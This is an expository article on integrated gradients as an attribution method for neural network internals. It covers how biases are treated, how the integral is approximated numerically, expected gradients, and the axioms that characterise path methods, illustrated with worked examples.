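# Integrated gradients for internal components of neural networks, and why biases are folded into weights

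## Networks, biases and the problem of dividing credit

Integrated gradients is a method for dividing a neural network's output among the quantities that produced it. The calculation follows a straight line from a reference point, called the baseline, to the actual values, and adds up the slope of the output along the way. Each quantity gets a signed score, and the scores sum to the difference between the actual output and the output at the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) brought the method into machine learning to score inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph. Researchers have since applied it inside networks to score neurons, learned features and the connections between them.

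Networks also contain biases, which are constants that contribute to the output but don't depend on the input. Before computing attribution scores, some researchers rewrite each bias as a weight on an extra activation that always equals 1. This doesn't change the network's function, but it can change the scores.

### One layer in numbers

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x and turns it into another list using the formula act(Wx + b). W is a table of weights, and each weight sets how strongly one incoming number counts towards one outgoing number. The list b contains one constant, called a bias, for each outgoing number, and the layer adds it to that number's weighted sum. The layer then applies the nonlinear function act to each result separately. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones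 with zero. Without a nonlinear function between them, the layers would be equivalent to a single linear formula.

The numbers a layer outputs are called activations, each position in that list is a neuron, and the layers between the input and the final output are hidden layers. The formula also covers the convolutional layers of image networks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that these layers are matrix multiplications once the image's pixels are arranged in columns.

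Take a layer with two inputs and two neurons, and let the network's output be the sum of the two activations:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Neuron 1: ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 3) | Neuron 2: ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 4) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 4 |

At (3, 1), the weighted sum in neuron 1 is 6 − 1 = 5, and adding the bias of −3 gives 2. The weighted sum in neuron 2 is 3 − 2 = 1, and adding the bias of 4 gives 5.

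The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that input rises slightly. At (3, 1), raising x₁ by 0.1 adds 0.2 to neuron 1 and 0.1 to neuron 2, so the output rises by 0.3 and the slope for x₁ is 3. The slope for x₂ is −3. At (1, 1), the weighted sum in neuron 1 is too low, so ReLU returns zero and only neuron 2 responds to small changes. The slopes there are 1 and −2. The gradient therefore depends on the input values, even though the weights stay the same.

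A layer can be described by feature directions as well as by individual neurons. The two activations at (3, 1) form the vector (2, 5), and a feature direction is a direction in that vector's space that represents some property of the input. The feature's strength is the vector's component along that direction. For the direction (0.6, 0.8), the strength is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, give the usual reason for using feature directions, which is that single neurons in real networks do not correspond to single features.

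### What a bias does

In the example, the bias of −3 acts as a threshold, keeping neuron 1 at zero until 2x₁ − x₂ exceeds 3. The bias of +4 gives neuron 2 a default output of 4 when both inputs are zero. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) used the threshold effect to disable filters, which are groups of neurons that share the same weights across an image. They set a filter's bias to minus infinity in an image classifier so that no input could turn the filter on.

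A bias is constant, but its effect on the output depends on the input. At (3, 1), both biases reach the output and together add 1. At (1, 1), neuron 1 is off, so its −3 disappears and the biases add 4. This explains a surprising result that Wang and colleagues cite, in which a network that used only its bias terms still classified more than 30% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly. The dataset has 100 classes, so random guessing would be right about 1% of the time. The image still determined which ReLUs were on, and therefore which biases reached the output.

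Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, set the biases to zero in more than 20 classifiers trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Most of the networks stopped working. The exceptions were the few without batch normalisation, a step that re-centres and rescales activations, and only one of those lost more than 1% of its accuracy. Batch normalisation adds constants of its own, which may explain the pattern. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, found that these hidden constants are often much larger than the explicit bias parameters.

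Still, the dependence on biases comes partly from how networks are trained. Grabska-Barwińska also shrank the biases of two networks to zero and retrained the weights to match the original outputs. VGG-16 recovered its performance completely, and ResNet-50 recovered more than 99% of it.

### Why credit is hard to divide

For a linear function, each variable's share of a change in the output is unambiguous. If f = 2x + 5y, and x rises by 3 while y rises by 1, then x accounts for 6 of the change and y for 5. Each variable's slope is the same everywhere, so the split does not depend on which variable changed first or where the slopes are measured.

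When x goes from 1 to 3 and y from 1 to 4, the product f = xy rises from 1 to 12, so there are 11 units to divide. If x moves first, it adds 2 and y adds 9. If y moves first, it adds 3 and x adds 8. Nothing in the function favours either order. Multiplying each variable's starting slope by its change gives 2 for x and 3 for y, a total of 5 rather than 11. The final slopes give 8 and 9, a total of 17. Part of the increase exists only because both variables grew, and slopes measured at one point cannot divide that part between them.

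*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives the example of a firm that buys parts abroad. Its spending is the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86. Multiplying each factor's change by its final slope attributes 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate. These add up to 130.5, more than the actual increase, which is a problem if two departments' bonuses depend on the attributions.

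A slope can also give a variable too little credit. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, which is called saturation. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a score based on that slope gives x no credit, even though x is the only variable and increasing it from 0 raised the output from 0 to 1.

One solution is to increase the variables together and measure the slopes along the way. In the product example, if x and y move in a straight line from start to finish, the slope for x averages 2.5 and the slope for y averages 2. The shares are then 2 × 2.5 = 5 for x and 3 × 2 = 6 for y, which add up to 11. This is integrated gradients applied to two variables. Averaging over the two possible orders also gives 5 and 6, but Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two methods always match only for functions that are sums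 of such products and single-variable terms. ReLU networks are generally not of that kind.

### Dividing an amount, or changing something and looking

All of this is attribution, which divides a fixed amount into signed shares, one for each part. Another way to find out what a component does is to change its activation and measure the effect on the output. Ablation replaces the activation with zero or with its average, while patching replaces it with the value it takes on another input.

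The two approaches give different numbers even in the toy product. Resetting x to 1 lowers the output from 12 to 4, a loss of 8, while resetting y to 1 instead gives a loss of 9. The losses sum to 17, although the whole change was only 11, because ablation measures what would happen without each part, and those effects need not add up to the total. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, explain how the two approaches are related for hidden neurons. The integrated-gradients scores of a whole layer sum to the effect of resetting all its neurons at once to their baseline values, but this equality does not hold in general when only some of the neurons are reset.

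Ablation has the advantage of measuring the effect of an actual change to the network. But Bushnaq and colleagues, who ablate connections between features, warn that the edited activations may be unlike anything the network normally produces, so a big effect might partly reflect how unusual the edit is. Integrated gradients does not entirely avoid this problem, since the points between the baseline and the actual values can be unusual too.

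Much of the work on network internals uses both tools to look for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given task. Attribution scores can suggest which parts belong to the circuit, and researchers test the claim by ablating or patching everything else.

The parts can be neurons, but in recent work they are often features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few feature directions from a large learned dictionary, plus an error term. Each feature can then receive its own score.

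### From telephone bills to hidden features

The mathematics behind integrated gradients predates the networks it is applied to. In 1974 the game theorists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a theory of how to value players in games with so many participants that no single one matters much. Four years later, Billera, Heath and Raanan applied it in *Internal Telephone Billing Rates* to an institution that buys a service in bulk and charges many small users for it. The rates had to be fair and cover the whole cost. Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984) identify the institution as Cornell University and suggest the same pricing for cargo.

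Completeness, the property that attributions add up to the change in the output, comes from the requirement that shares cover the whole cost. Economists went on to study which sharing rules meet this requirement along with other sensible conditions. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, gave a direct proof that additive sharing rules are sums of path methods, which track how the cost builds up along some route from zero demand to full demand. Sun and Sundararajan then loosened the set-up so that variables can start anywhere, not just at zero, and shares can be negative, which makes little sense for a telephone bill but is normal for a pixel that counts against a label.

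Mukund Sundararajan connects the two fields. He co-wrote both the 2011 paper and the 2017 paper, which applied the Aumann-Shapley rule to the inputs of neural networks and named it integrated gradients. In May 2018 he, Dhamdhere and Yan extended the idea to hidden neurons by working out how much of the inputs' credit flows through each neuron. Two months later Shrikumar and colleagues showed that integrating over the hidden layer's own activations gives the same number and is easier to program. The neuron version was still in use in 2024, when *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* applied it to models that rank search results.

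Applying integrated gradients to connections between hidden features is more recent. *Interpretability*, a short post from May 2024 by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommends the method for measuring how strongly a feature in one layer acts on a feature in the next. Its example layer has the "bias folded in". In the same month, Bushnaq and colleagues, from the same group, stated the convention in full and explained that without separate bias terms, zero input gives zero output, and attribution gets easier. Srinivas and Fleuret had already used extra inputs for biases in 2019, and they called this standard in the analysis of linear models.

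### The share that belongs to no input

The two-neuron network outputs 7 at (3, 1). Multiplying each input by its slope gives 9 for x₁ and −3 for x₂, a total of 6. The remaining 1 comes from the biases. But the network already outputs 4 when both inputs are zero, so measuring from that baseline leaves only 3 to divide. The total credit for the inputs could therefore reasonably be 6 or 3, or 7 if we require them to account for the whole output.

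Srinivas and Fleuret attribute the difficulty to the fact that a linear model with D inputs has D weights and one bias, so a list of D scores has no place for the bias. In a deep network, the amount left out can be very large. Grabska-Barwińska fed ResNet-50 a photograph of a gazelle, and the score for the class "gazelle" was 18.3. For many of the layers, multiplying the activations by their slopes and adding up the results gave a negative total, so the biases in later layers had to contribute more than the entire score.

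Two methods can also divide the credit differently even when both sets of scores add up correctly. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has two biases, both equal to 1. At x = 2, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns the full output of 1 to x. Srinivas and Fleuret, who give biases their own scores, assign all of it to the constant at the front and nothing to x. Both sets of scores sum to 1. A bias is present whatever the input values are and belongs to no particular input, so it is unclear what should get its share of the credit.

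## How integrated gradients are defined and computed

### The formula

Let F be a single number that a network outputs, such as the score for one class, let x be the input, and let x′ be the baseline. The integrated-gradients (IG) score of variable i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + a(x − x′)) da

As a goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + a(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. At each point on the line, the partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ is the slope of F as xᵢ changes and the other variables stay fixed. Integrating this slope over a from 0 to 1 gives its average along the line. The factor in front, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is the change in variable i from the baseline to the input.

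So each score is an average slope multiplied by a distance. A variable with the same value in the baseline and the input scores zero, however steep the slope.

Completeness takes only a few lines to prove. Write g(a) for the output at point a on the line, so that g(a) = F(x′ + a(x − x′)). As a increases, each variable moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The chain rule then gives the slope of g:

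g′(a) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + a(x − x′))

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The right-hand side becomes the sum of the IG scores. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left-hand side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Therefore

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

ReLU networks have kinks, where the slope changes abruptly and has no single value. These kinks don't affect the integral if the line only crosses them, because isolated points add nothing to an integral. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore require F to be continuous, but differentiable only almost everywhere.

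IG can miss a change in output that happens at a jump. Suppose a model outputs 0 for any loan balance below 1,000 and 1 for any balance above it. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so IG gives the balance no credit for raising the output by 1 when it moves from 500 to 1,500. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) lists this kind of bucketing among the obstacles to using IG on banks' loss forecasts.

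### Two worked examples

For F = x₁x₂, the output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 6 at the input (2, 3). At a fraction a of the way along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ = 2a and x₂ = 3a.

The slope for x₁ is the current value of x₂, which is 3a. Its average over the line is 1.5, so x₁ scores 2 × 1.5 = 3. The slope for x₂ is 2a, with an average of 1, so x₂ scores 3 × 1 = 3. The two scores add up to 6, as they should.

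A simpler method, gradient times input, multiplies each variable by the output's slope with respect to that variable at the actual input, without integrating. Here it gives 2 × 3 = 6 for x₁ and 3 × 2 = 6 for x₂, for a total of 12, twice the output. Each variable gets credit for the entire product because its slope is measured with the other variable already at its full value.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, explain the mismatch with a Taylor expansion, which writes a change in F as a sum of first-order terms (slope times change), plus terms for curvature and for variables that change together. Going back from (2, 3) to (0, 0), the variables change by −2 and −3. The first-order terms are −6 and −6, and the joint term is (−2) × (−3) = 6, which gives the correct total of −6. Gradient times input keeps the first-order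 terms and drops the joint one. If the joint term is split equally between the two variables, each variable's total is −3, which is its IG score with the sign flipped because the expansion runs backwards.

Gradient times input gives x too little credit in the saturation example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, because the slope there is zero. IG averages the slope along the line from a baseline of 0 to the input, where x = 2a as a goes from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 until a reaches 0.5 and 0 from then on, so it averages 0.5, and x gets an IG score of 2 × 0.5 = 1.

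Real classifiers saturate just as badly. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* describes a photograph that the image classifier Inception labelled "fireboat" with a score of 0.999961. Gradient times input, summed over every pixel value, was 0.000046. When the researchers dimmed the photograph towards black, the score barely changed until brightness fell below 20%. At low brightness, the largest gradients were on the boat and its jet of water. Closer to full brightness, the area around the boat became relatively more important, but gradients at those brightness levels were so small that they contributed little to the integral.

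### Replacing the integral with a sum

Nobody can integrate a typical deep network with pen and paper, so software measures the slopes at m evenly spaced points and averages them:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

Each point needs a forward pass, which computes the output, and a backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the input. One backward pass gives the slopes for all the variables, so the number of passes depends on m, not on the number of variables. This is a large part of the method's appeal for photographs with 150,000 pixel values. The points are independent of each other, so a computer can process them in batches. Even so, Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023), in *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, estimate that an explanation takes 50 to 1,000 times as much computation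 as the prediction.

In the product example, the sum gives each variable 3(m + 1)/m, which is 3.3 with ten steps and 3.03 with a hundred. The error is 3/m, so doubling the steps halves it. With a zero baseline, IG with m = 1 is the same as gradient times input, which gives 6 here. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports the same halving for a variant of IG that follows causal paths, tested on synthetic data with 100 features.

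Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was so nonlinear. Their range is still a common starting point. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses 200 steps for plain IG and several of its variants. A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, uses 50 steps by default but warns that an accurate result can take thousands. Language models tend to need more steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested 100 to 1,500 steps and settled on 500 for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for Qwen.

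The number of steps needed depends on how abruptly the slopes change along the line. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (Swain and Singhi, 2024) derives an approximate bound on the error: each step adds at most half the rate at which the slope is changing, multiplied by the square of the step's width. A stretch with a constant slope therefore adds no error. In a ReLU network the slope jumps at each kink instead of changing gradually, and the error depends on where the sample points land. With ten steps on the saturation example, four points fall before the kink and the fifth lands on it, where software normally takes ReLU's slope to be zero. As a result, x scores 0.8 instead of 1. With eleven steps, it scores 0.91.

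An image classifier's output often changes mostly within a small part of the line. In one of Bhat and Raychowdhury's examples, the probability of the correct class had already reached 0.83 at a = 0.25, and it ended at 0.89. With 20 evenly spaced steps, 15 would be spent on the remaining 0.06 increase in probability.

### Checking the result

Completeness provides a quick test of the approximation. The exact scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), which takes two forward passes to compute, so any gap between this difference and the sum of the approximate scores must come from the approximation. If there is a gap, Sundararajan and colleagues advise increasing the number of steps. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) includes a proof that the gap equals the numerical error in the integral of all the slopes combined.

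However, this is only the error in the total, and errors in individual scores can cancel. For example, if F = x₁² − x₂², the correct scores at (1, 1) with a zero baseline are 1 and −1. A one-step sum gives 2 and −2, so both scores are off by 100%, but the gap is zero. Swain and Singhi note more generally that the gap is only a lower bound on the true error.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters. In a ReLU network, the slopes are constant between one kink and the next. Their algorithm therefore computes the exact integral by finding every kink along the line, taking one gradient in each piece, and weighting it by the length of the piece. They applied it to three classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a black image as the baseline. They compared the exact scores with approximate ones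 that used as many steps as the completeness check required. They also counted how many sample points it took to get consistently within 5% of the exact scores, leaving out images that needed more than 1,000.

| Network | Average error after the completeness check | Gradients for the exact result | Points for 5% error, left-hand sum | Points for 5% error, trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25% | 2,583 | 137 | 92 |
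| Medium | 24% | 3,579 | 150 | 92 |
| Big | 45% | 14,065 | 269 | 223 |

An average error of 24% to 45% is large for scores that had passed the recommended test. But the table suggests that the remedy needs only modest computation, since a few hundred points were enough for most images even when the line had thousands of pieces. These networks are small, though, and the exact method works only on piecewise-linear ones. Swain and Singhi note that it can't handle attention or layer normalisation, which are both standard in language models.

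When a network's exact scores can't be computed, researchers can rerun the calculation with many more steps and compare the scores one by one. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) used 300 steps as the reference for the image classifier AlexNet and found 128 sufficient. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which scores routes through an image network, used 512 steps as the reference. At 64 steps, the error in a single route's score was at least a hundred times smaller than a typical score, and the lists of top-scoring routes overlapped by more than 90% for the vast majority of images. This comparison takes more computation than the completeness check, but errors in different scores can't cancel out.

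The completeness check is also useless for methods whose attributions add up to the correct total by design. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) divides a language model's output probability among its layers, and credits each step with the actual change in probability rather than slope times distance. The intermediate values cancel, so the total is exact whether there are 4 steps or 64. This is harmless in IG-Lens because each layer gets only one number. But if a method divided each observed change among thousands of features according to their slopes, the shares could be wrong even though the total was exact.

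### Getting more from each step

The improvement that requires the least extra computation is to change how the points are weighted. The trapezoidal rule averages the slopes at the two ends of each step, whereas the ordinary one-sided sum uses the slope at only one end. It is exact on the product example with a single step. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that it cut the number of points per image by 20% to 40% on average, although it did worse on some images for every network. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) also reports a marked improvement over the one-sided sum for a smooth statistical model.

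The points can also go where the slopes change fastest. Bhat and Raychowdhury split the line into a few equal intervals and measure the output at each boundary. They then assign steps to each interval in proportion to the square root of the change in output, because assigning them in direct proportion left almost no steps for intervals where the output changed little. On InceptionV3, a later version of the fireboat classifier, the square-root rule reduced the number of steps needed by a factor of 2.7 for a completeness gap of 0.02 and 3.6 for a gap of 0.005. The extra measurements took at most 3.2% of the running time.

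Swain and Singhi instead choose the points once for each model. They estimate how quickly the slopes change on 200 images, find the set of points that minimises their error bound, and reuse it for every other image. On the same classifier, this reduced the average gap from 71% of the correct total to 40% with 16 points, from 17% to 12% with 64, and from 6.6% to 6.5% with 128. The method therefore helps most when few points are used, and even with 128 points the average gap stayed above the recommended 5%.

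Both teams measured numerical accuracy by the completeness gap. Given what Sotoudeh and Thakur found, a smaller gap is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that the individual scores improved by the same factor.

### Expected gradients

Sampling the line at random is another option, and it allows the baseline to vary as well. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, call this expected gradients. The score of variable i is the average, over random draws, of

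(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + a(x − x′))

Each draw picks a baseline x′ from a set of data, usually the training set, and a number a between 0 and 1. As the number of draws grows, the result converges to the IG scores averaged over all the baselines. These averaged scores add up to F(x) minus the average of F over the baselines.

One motivation for expected gradients was the problem of choosing a baseline. If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel always scores zero, even if its blackness matters. Averaging over many baselines avoids this, but a full integral for each one takes a lot of computation. One calculation in *XU-RS* (2026) used 128 baselines for a language model, with 512 points for each baseline except the five hardest and 2,048 for each of those five. This took 73,216 gradient evaluations. Expected gradients avoids the separate integrals by sampling a baseline and a point on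 its line together in each draw.

In the product example, x₁ and x₂ each score 3 at the input (2, 3) when the baseline is (0, 0). When the baseline is (2, 0), x₁ doesn't change along the path, so it scores 0 and x₂ scores 6. If both baselines are equally likely, expected gradients averages these scores to 1.5 for x₁ and 4.5 for x₂.

Completeness relative to x′ generally fails if the baselines are drawn from the line between x′ and x instead of from the data. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) studies this kind of sampling, which amounts to giving some parts of the line more weight than others. In the product example, drawing the baseline evenly from the line between (0, 0) and (2, 3) gives each variable a score of 2, for a total of 4 instead of 6.

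Random sampling also adds noise. With the baseline at zero in the product example, a single draw gives each variable 6a, which can be anywhere from 0 to 6. After 100 draws, the typical error is about 0.17, compared with 0.03 for 100 evenly spaced steps.

Erion and colleagues could tolerate the noise because they used the scores during training. They added a penalty that pushed the network towards scores with a desired property, such as similar values for neighbouring pixels. Ordinary IG would need tens to hundreds of extra gradient calculations at every training step, and they cite earlier work in which IG made training up to 30 times slower. With expected gradients, one draw per example at each step was enough, because the errors averaged out over training. They used 100 draws for the attribution maps of the finished networks.

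They also compared the scores from expected gradients with those from ordinary IG on 18 benchmark measures, which test whether a method identifies the features that matter most to a model. Expected gradients did better on 17 of them, but usually by a small margin, such as 3.731 against 3.667. The reported p-value of 0.00007 overstates the evidence, because the test treats the 18 measures as independent when they are closely related and computed on synthetic data.

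## The axioms, and whether they single out one method

Benchmarks for attribution methods are hard to interpret. A method may do badly because its scores are wrong, because the network is behaving oddly, or because the edited inputs in the test are unlike anything in the network's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues couldn't devise a test that separated these explanations, so they instead judged methods by axioms, which are properties that any reasonable attribution method should have.

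### Six axioms

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and the baseline differ in only one variable and the outputs differ, that variable's score is not zero. | In 1 − ReLU(1 − x), moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, so x must get some credit. |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | If F does not depend on a variable, that variable scores zero. | For F(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁, x₂ scores 0. |
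| Implementation invariance | If two networks give the same output for every input, their scores are the same. | ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so both versions give x the same score. |
| Completeness | The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). | If the output rises from 4 to 7, the scores sum to 3. |
| Linearity | The scores for aF + bG are a times the scores for F plus b times the scores for G. | If a model averages two networks, its scores are the averages of theirs. |
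| Symmetry preservation | If swapping two variables never changes F, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, their scores are equal. | For x₁x₂, with x going from (0, 0) to (2, 2), each variable scores 2. |

As the saturation example showed, gradient times input violates sensitivity (a). DeepLIFT, an older method, avoids this problem by replacing slopes with ratios of total changes, which it passes back through the network layer by layer. But this violates implementation invariance, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with two small networks:

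f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g differ only in where they add the bias of −1, and their outputs are always equal. At (3, 1), with a baseline of zero, both output 1. In f, the value entering the last ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT uses a ratio of 0.5 and gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the value entering the last ReLU rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1 and the scores are 2 and −1. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

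This protection covers only the inputs. Applying IG to the two hidden neurons, again with a baseline of zero, gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in f but 2 and −1 in g. The function from the hidden layer to the output differs between the networks, so moving a bias from one layer to another can change the scores of hidden neurons without changing the network's behaviour.

Some methods give up an axiom deliberately. *Causal Integrated Gradients* proves five of the six properties, but not sensitivity (b). This makes sense for a causal method, because a variable that the network never reads may still affect one that it does read.

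### Friedman's theorem

IG follows a straight line, but a similar calculation works for any path γ(t) that starts at the baseline when t = 0 and reaches the input when t = 1. The score of variable i is then

∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) × γᵢ′(t) dt

where γᵢ′(t) is how fast variable i is moving at time t. Methods of this form are called path methods, and a path is monotone if no variable ever reverses direction.

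In the earlier example of F = x₁x₂, with x going from (0, 0) to (2, 3), IG gave each variable a score of 3. If x₁ moves first instead, the output stays at zero until x₂ moves, so x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 6. If x₂ moves first, the scores are 6 and 0. Economists also use a rule called serial cost sharing, in which all demands grow at the same speed and each one stops when it reaches its final value. Its path goes diagonally to (2, 2) and then to (2, 3), which gives scores of 2 and 4.

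All of these methods satisfy completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b), and so does any weighted average of them. Conversely, Friedman proved that in cost sharing, every method that satisfies these three axioms is a weighted average of monotone path methods. The average may include infinitely many paths, as Friedman noted in an earlier working paper. Cost-sharing methods automatically satisfy implementation invariance, because they depend only on the cost function and involve no network.

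This leaves a lot of freedom. In the product example, monotone paths can give x₁ any score from 0 to 6. According to *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026), once we fix a smooth path that doesn't cross itself, a set of axioms forces the formula above, so only the choice of path remains.

### Why neural networks fall outside the theorem

Sundararajan and colleagues applied Friedman's theorem directly to neural networks. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the theorem can't be applied this way.

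Friedman's theorem is about cost functions, which are zero when demand is zero, never fall as demand rises, and have slopes that change continuously. It also covers only rules that never assign negative shares. A network's output can fall as an input rises, ReLU makes its slopes jump, and negative scores are normal. Biases also usually make the output non-zero at a zero baseline, but this difference is harmless because subtracting a constant from F doesn't change its slopes.

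Lundstrom and colleagues give a counterexample with F = x₁x₂, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), and then to (1, 0). The second segment contributes 1 to the score for x₁, and the third contributes −1 to the score for x₂. This method satisfies completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance. But the product never falls here as either variable rises, so no monotone path or average of monotone paths can produce a negative score. The four axioms therefore allow methods outside Friedman's family.

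The same detour shows that completeness doesn't always imply sensitivity (a). For F = x₁(1 − x₂), the output rises from 0 to 1, and only x₁ differs between the baseline and the input. But x₁ changes only while x₂ = 1, when x₁ has no effect on the output, so x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1. Monotone paths avoid this because a variable that starts and ends at the same value never changes along them.

Similar detours occur inside networks. When the input moves in a straight line, a hidden neuron's activation can rise and then fall. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that methods following the hidden activations as the input moves are path methods whose paths may not be monotone.

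An additional axiom, called non-decreasing positivity, repairs the theorem. It requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as any variable moves from its baseline value towards its actual value. For networks with continuous slopes, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are exactly the weighted averages of monotone path methods. The proof adds a linear function steep enough to stop the output from ever falling, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and then uses linearity to subtract the linear function's scores. It is still an open question whether the original axioms alone allow methods that aren't averages of path methods.

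The repaired theorem extends to ReLU networks if the scores exist and the paths only cross the kinks and don't run along them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives a simple case where this condition fails. For max(x₁, x₂), the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on the kink, so the slopes don't exist and IG has no value.

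Software will still return an answer where the gradient is undefined. Suppose the network computes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, and the software uses its usual slope of zero at the kink. All the credit goes to x₂. If the network uses ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ instead, all the credit goes to x₁. The function is the same, so implementation invariance fails, and so does symmetry preservation. Exact ties should be rare in trained networks, though.

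Expected gradients preserves most of these properties. Lundstrom and colleagues found that implementation invariance, linearity and sensitivity (b) hold unchanged, but the other axioms have to be reworded. Symmetry preservation, for example, now requires two variables to be interchangeable across the whole distribution of baselines.

### Selecting the straight line

Sundararajan and colleagues used symmetry preservation to narrow this large family to a single method. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both go from 0 to 1, but x₁ is larger than x₂ for part of the path. One can then construct a function that treats the two variables identically and changes only during that part. The path method gives the variables different scores for this function, which violates symmetry preservation. The two variables must therefore stay equal along the whole path. From this, they concluded that IG is the only path method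 that preserves symmetry.

But the axiom applies only when the two variables share a starting value and a final value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, building on a criticism by Lerma and Lucas, describe a path that is straight in those cases and curved in others. Variable i follows

xᵢ′ + (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × t^((xᵢ − xᵢ′)²)

For F = x₁x₂, with x going from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), x₁ moves at a steady speed while x₂ covers most of its distance early. This path gives x₁ a score of 0.4 and x₂ a score of 0.1, whereas IG gives each 0.25. Both methods preserve symmetry. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), which proposes another curved path, therefore states that such methods keep the original axioms "except possibly Symmetry".

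Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap with affine scale invariance, which means that scores don't depend on the units of measurement. If we convert a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius in the input and the baseline, and adjust the network to match, the scores must stay the same. We can therefore choose units in which every variable that differs between the baseline and the input goes from 0 to 1. Symmetry preservation forces these variables to change at the same rate, so the path is straight, and it remains straight when we convert back to the original units.

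This result singles out IG among methods that use one monotone path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove results that don't assume a path in advance:

| Methods compared | Axioms that single out IG |
|---|---|
| Single monotone paths | Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance |
| All attribution methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
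| All attribution methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b), symmetric monotonicity, plus non-decreasing positivity for ReLU networks |
| All attribution methods with a baseline, for analytic functions only | A rule for products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation |

Proportionality requires each input's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), the output is 64 and the scores are 16 and 48. The rule is sensible for dividing a return among investors in a common fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks less natural in machine learning.

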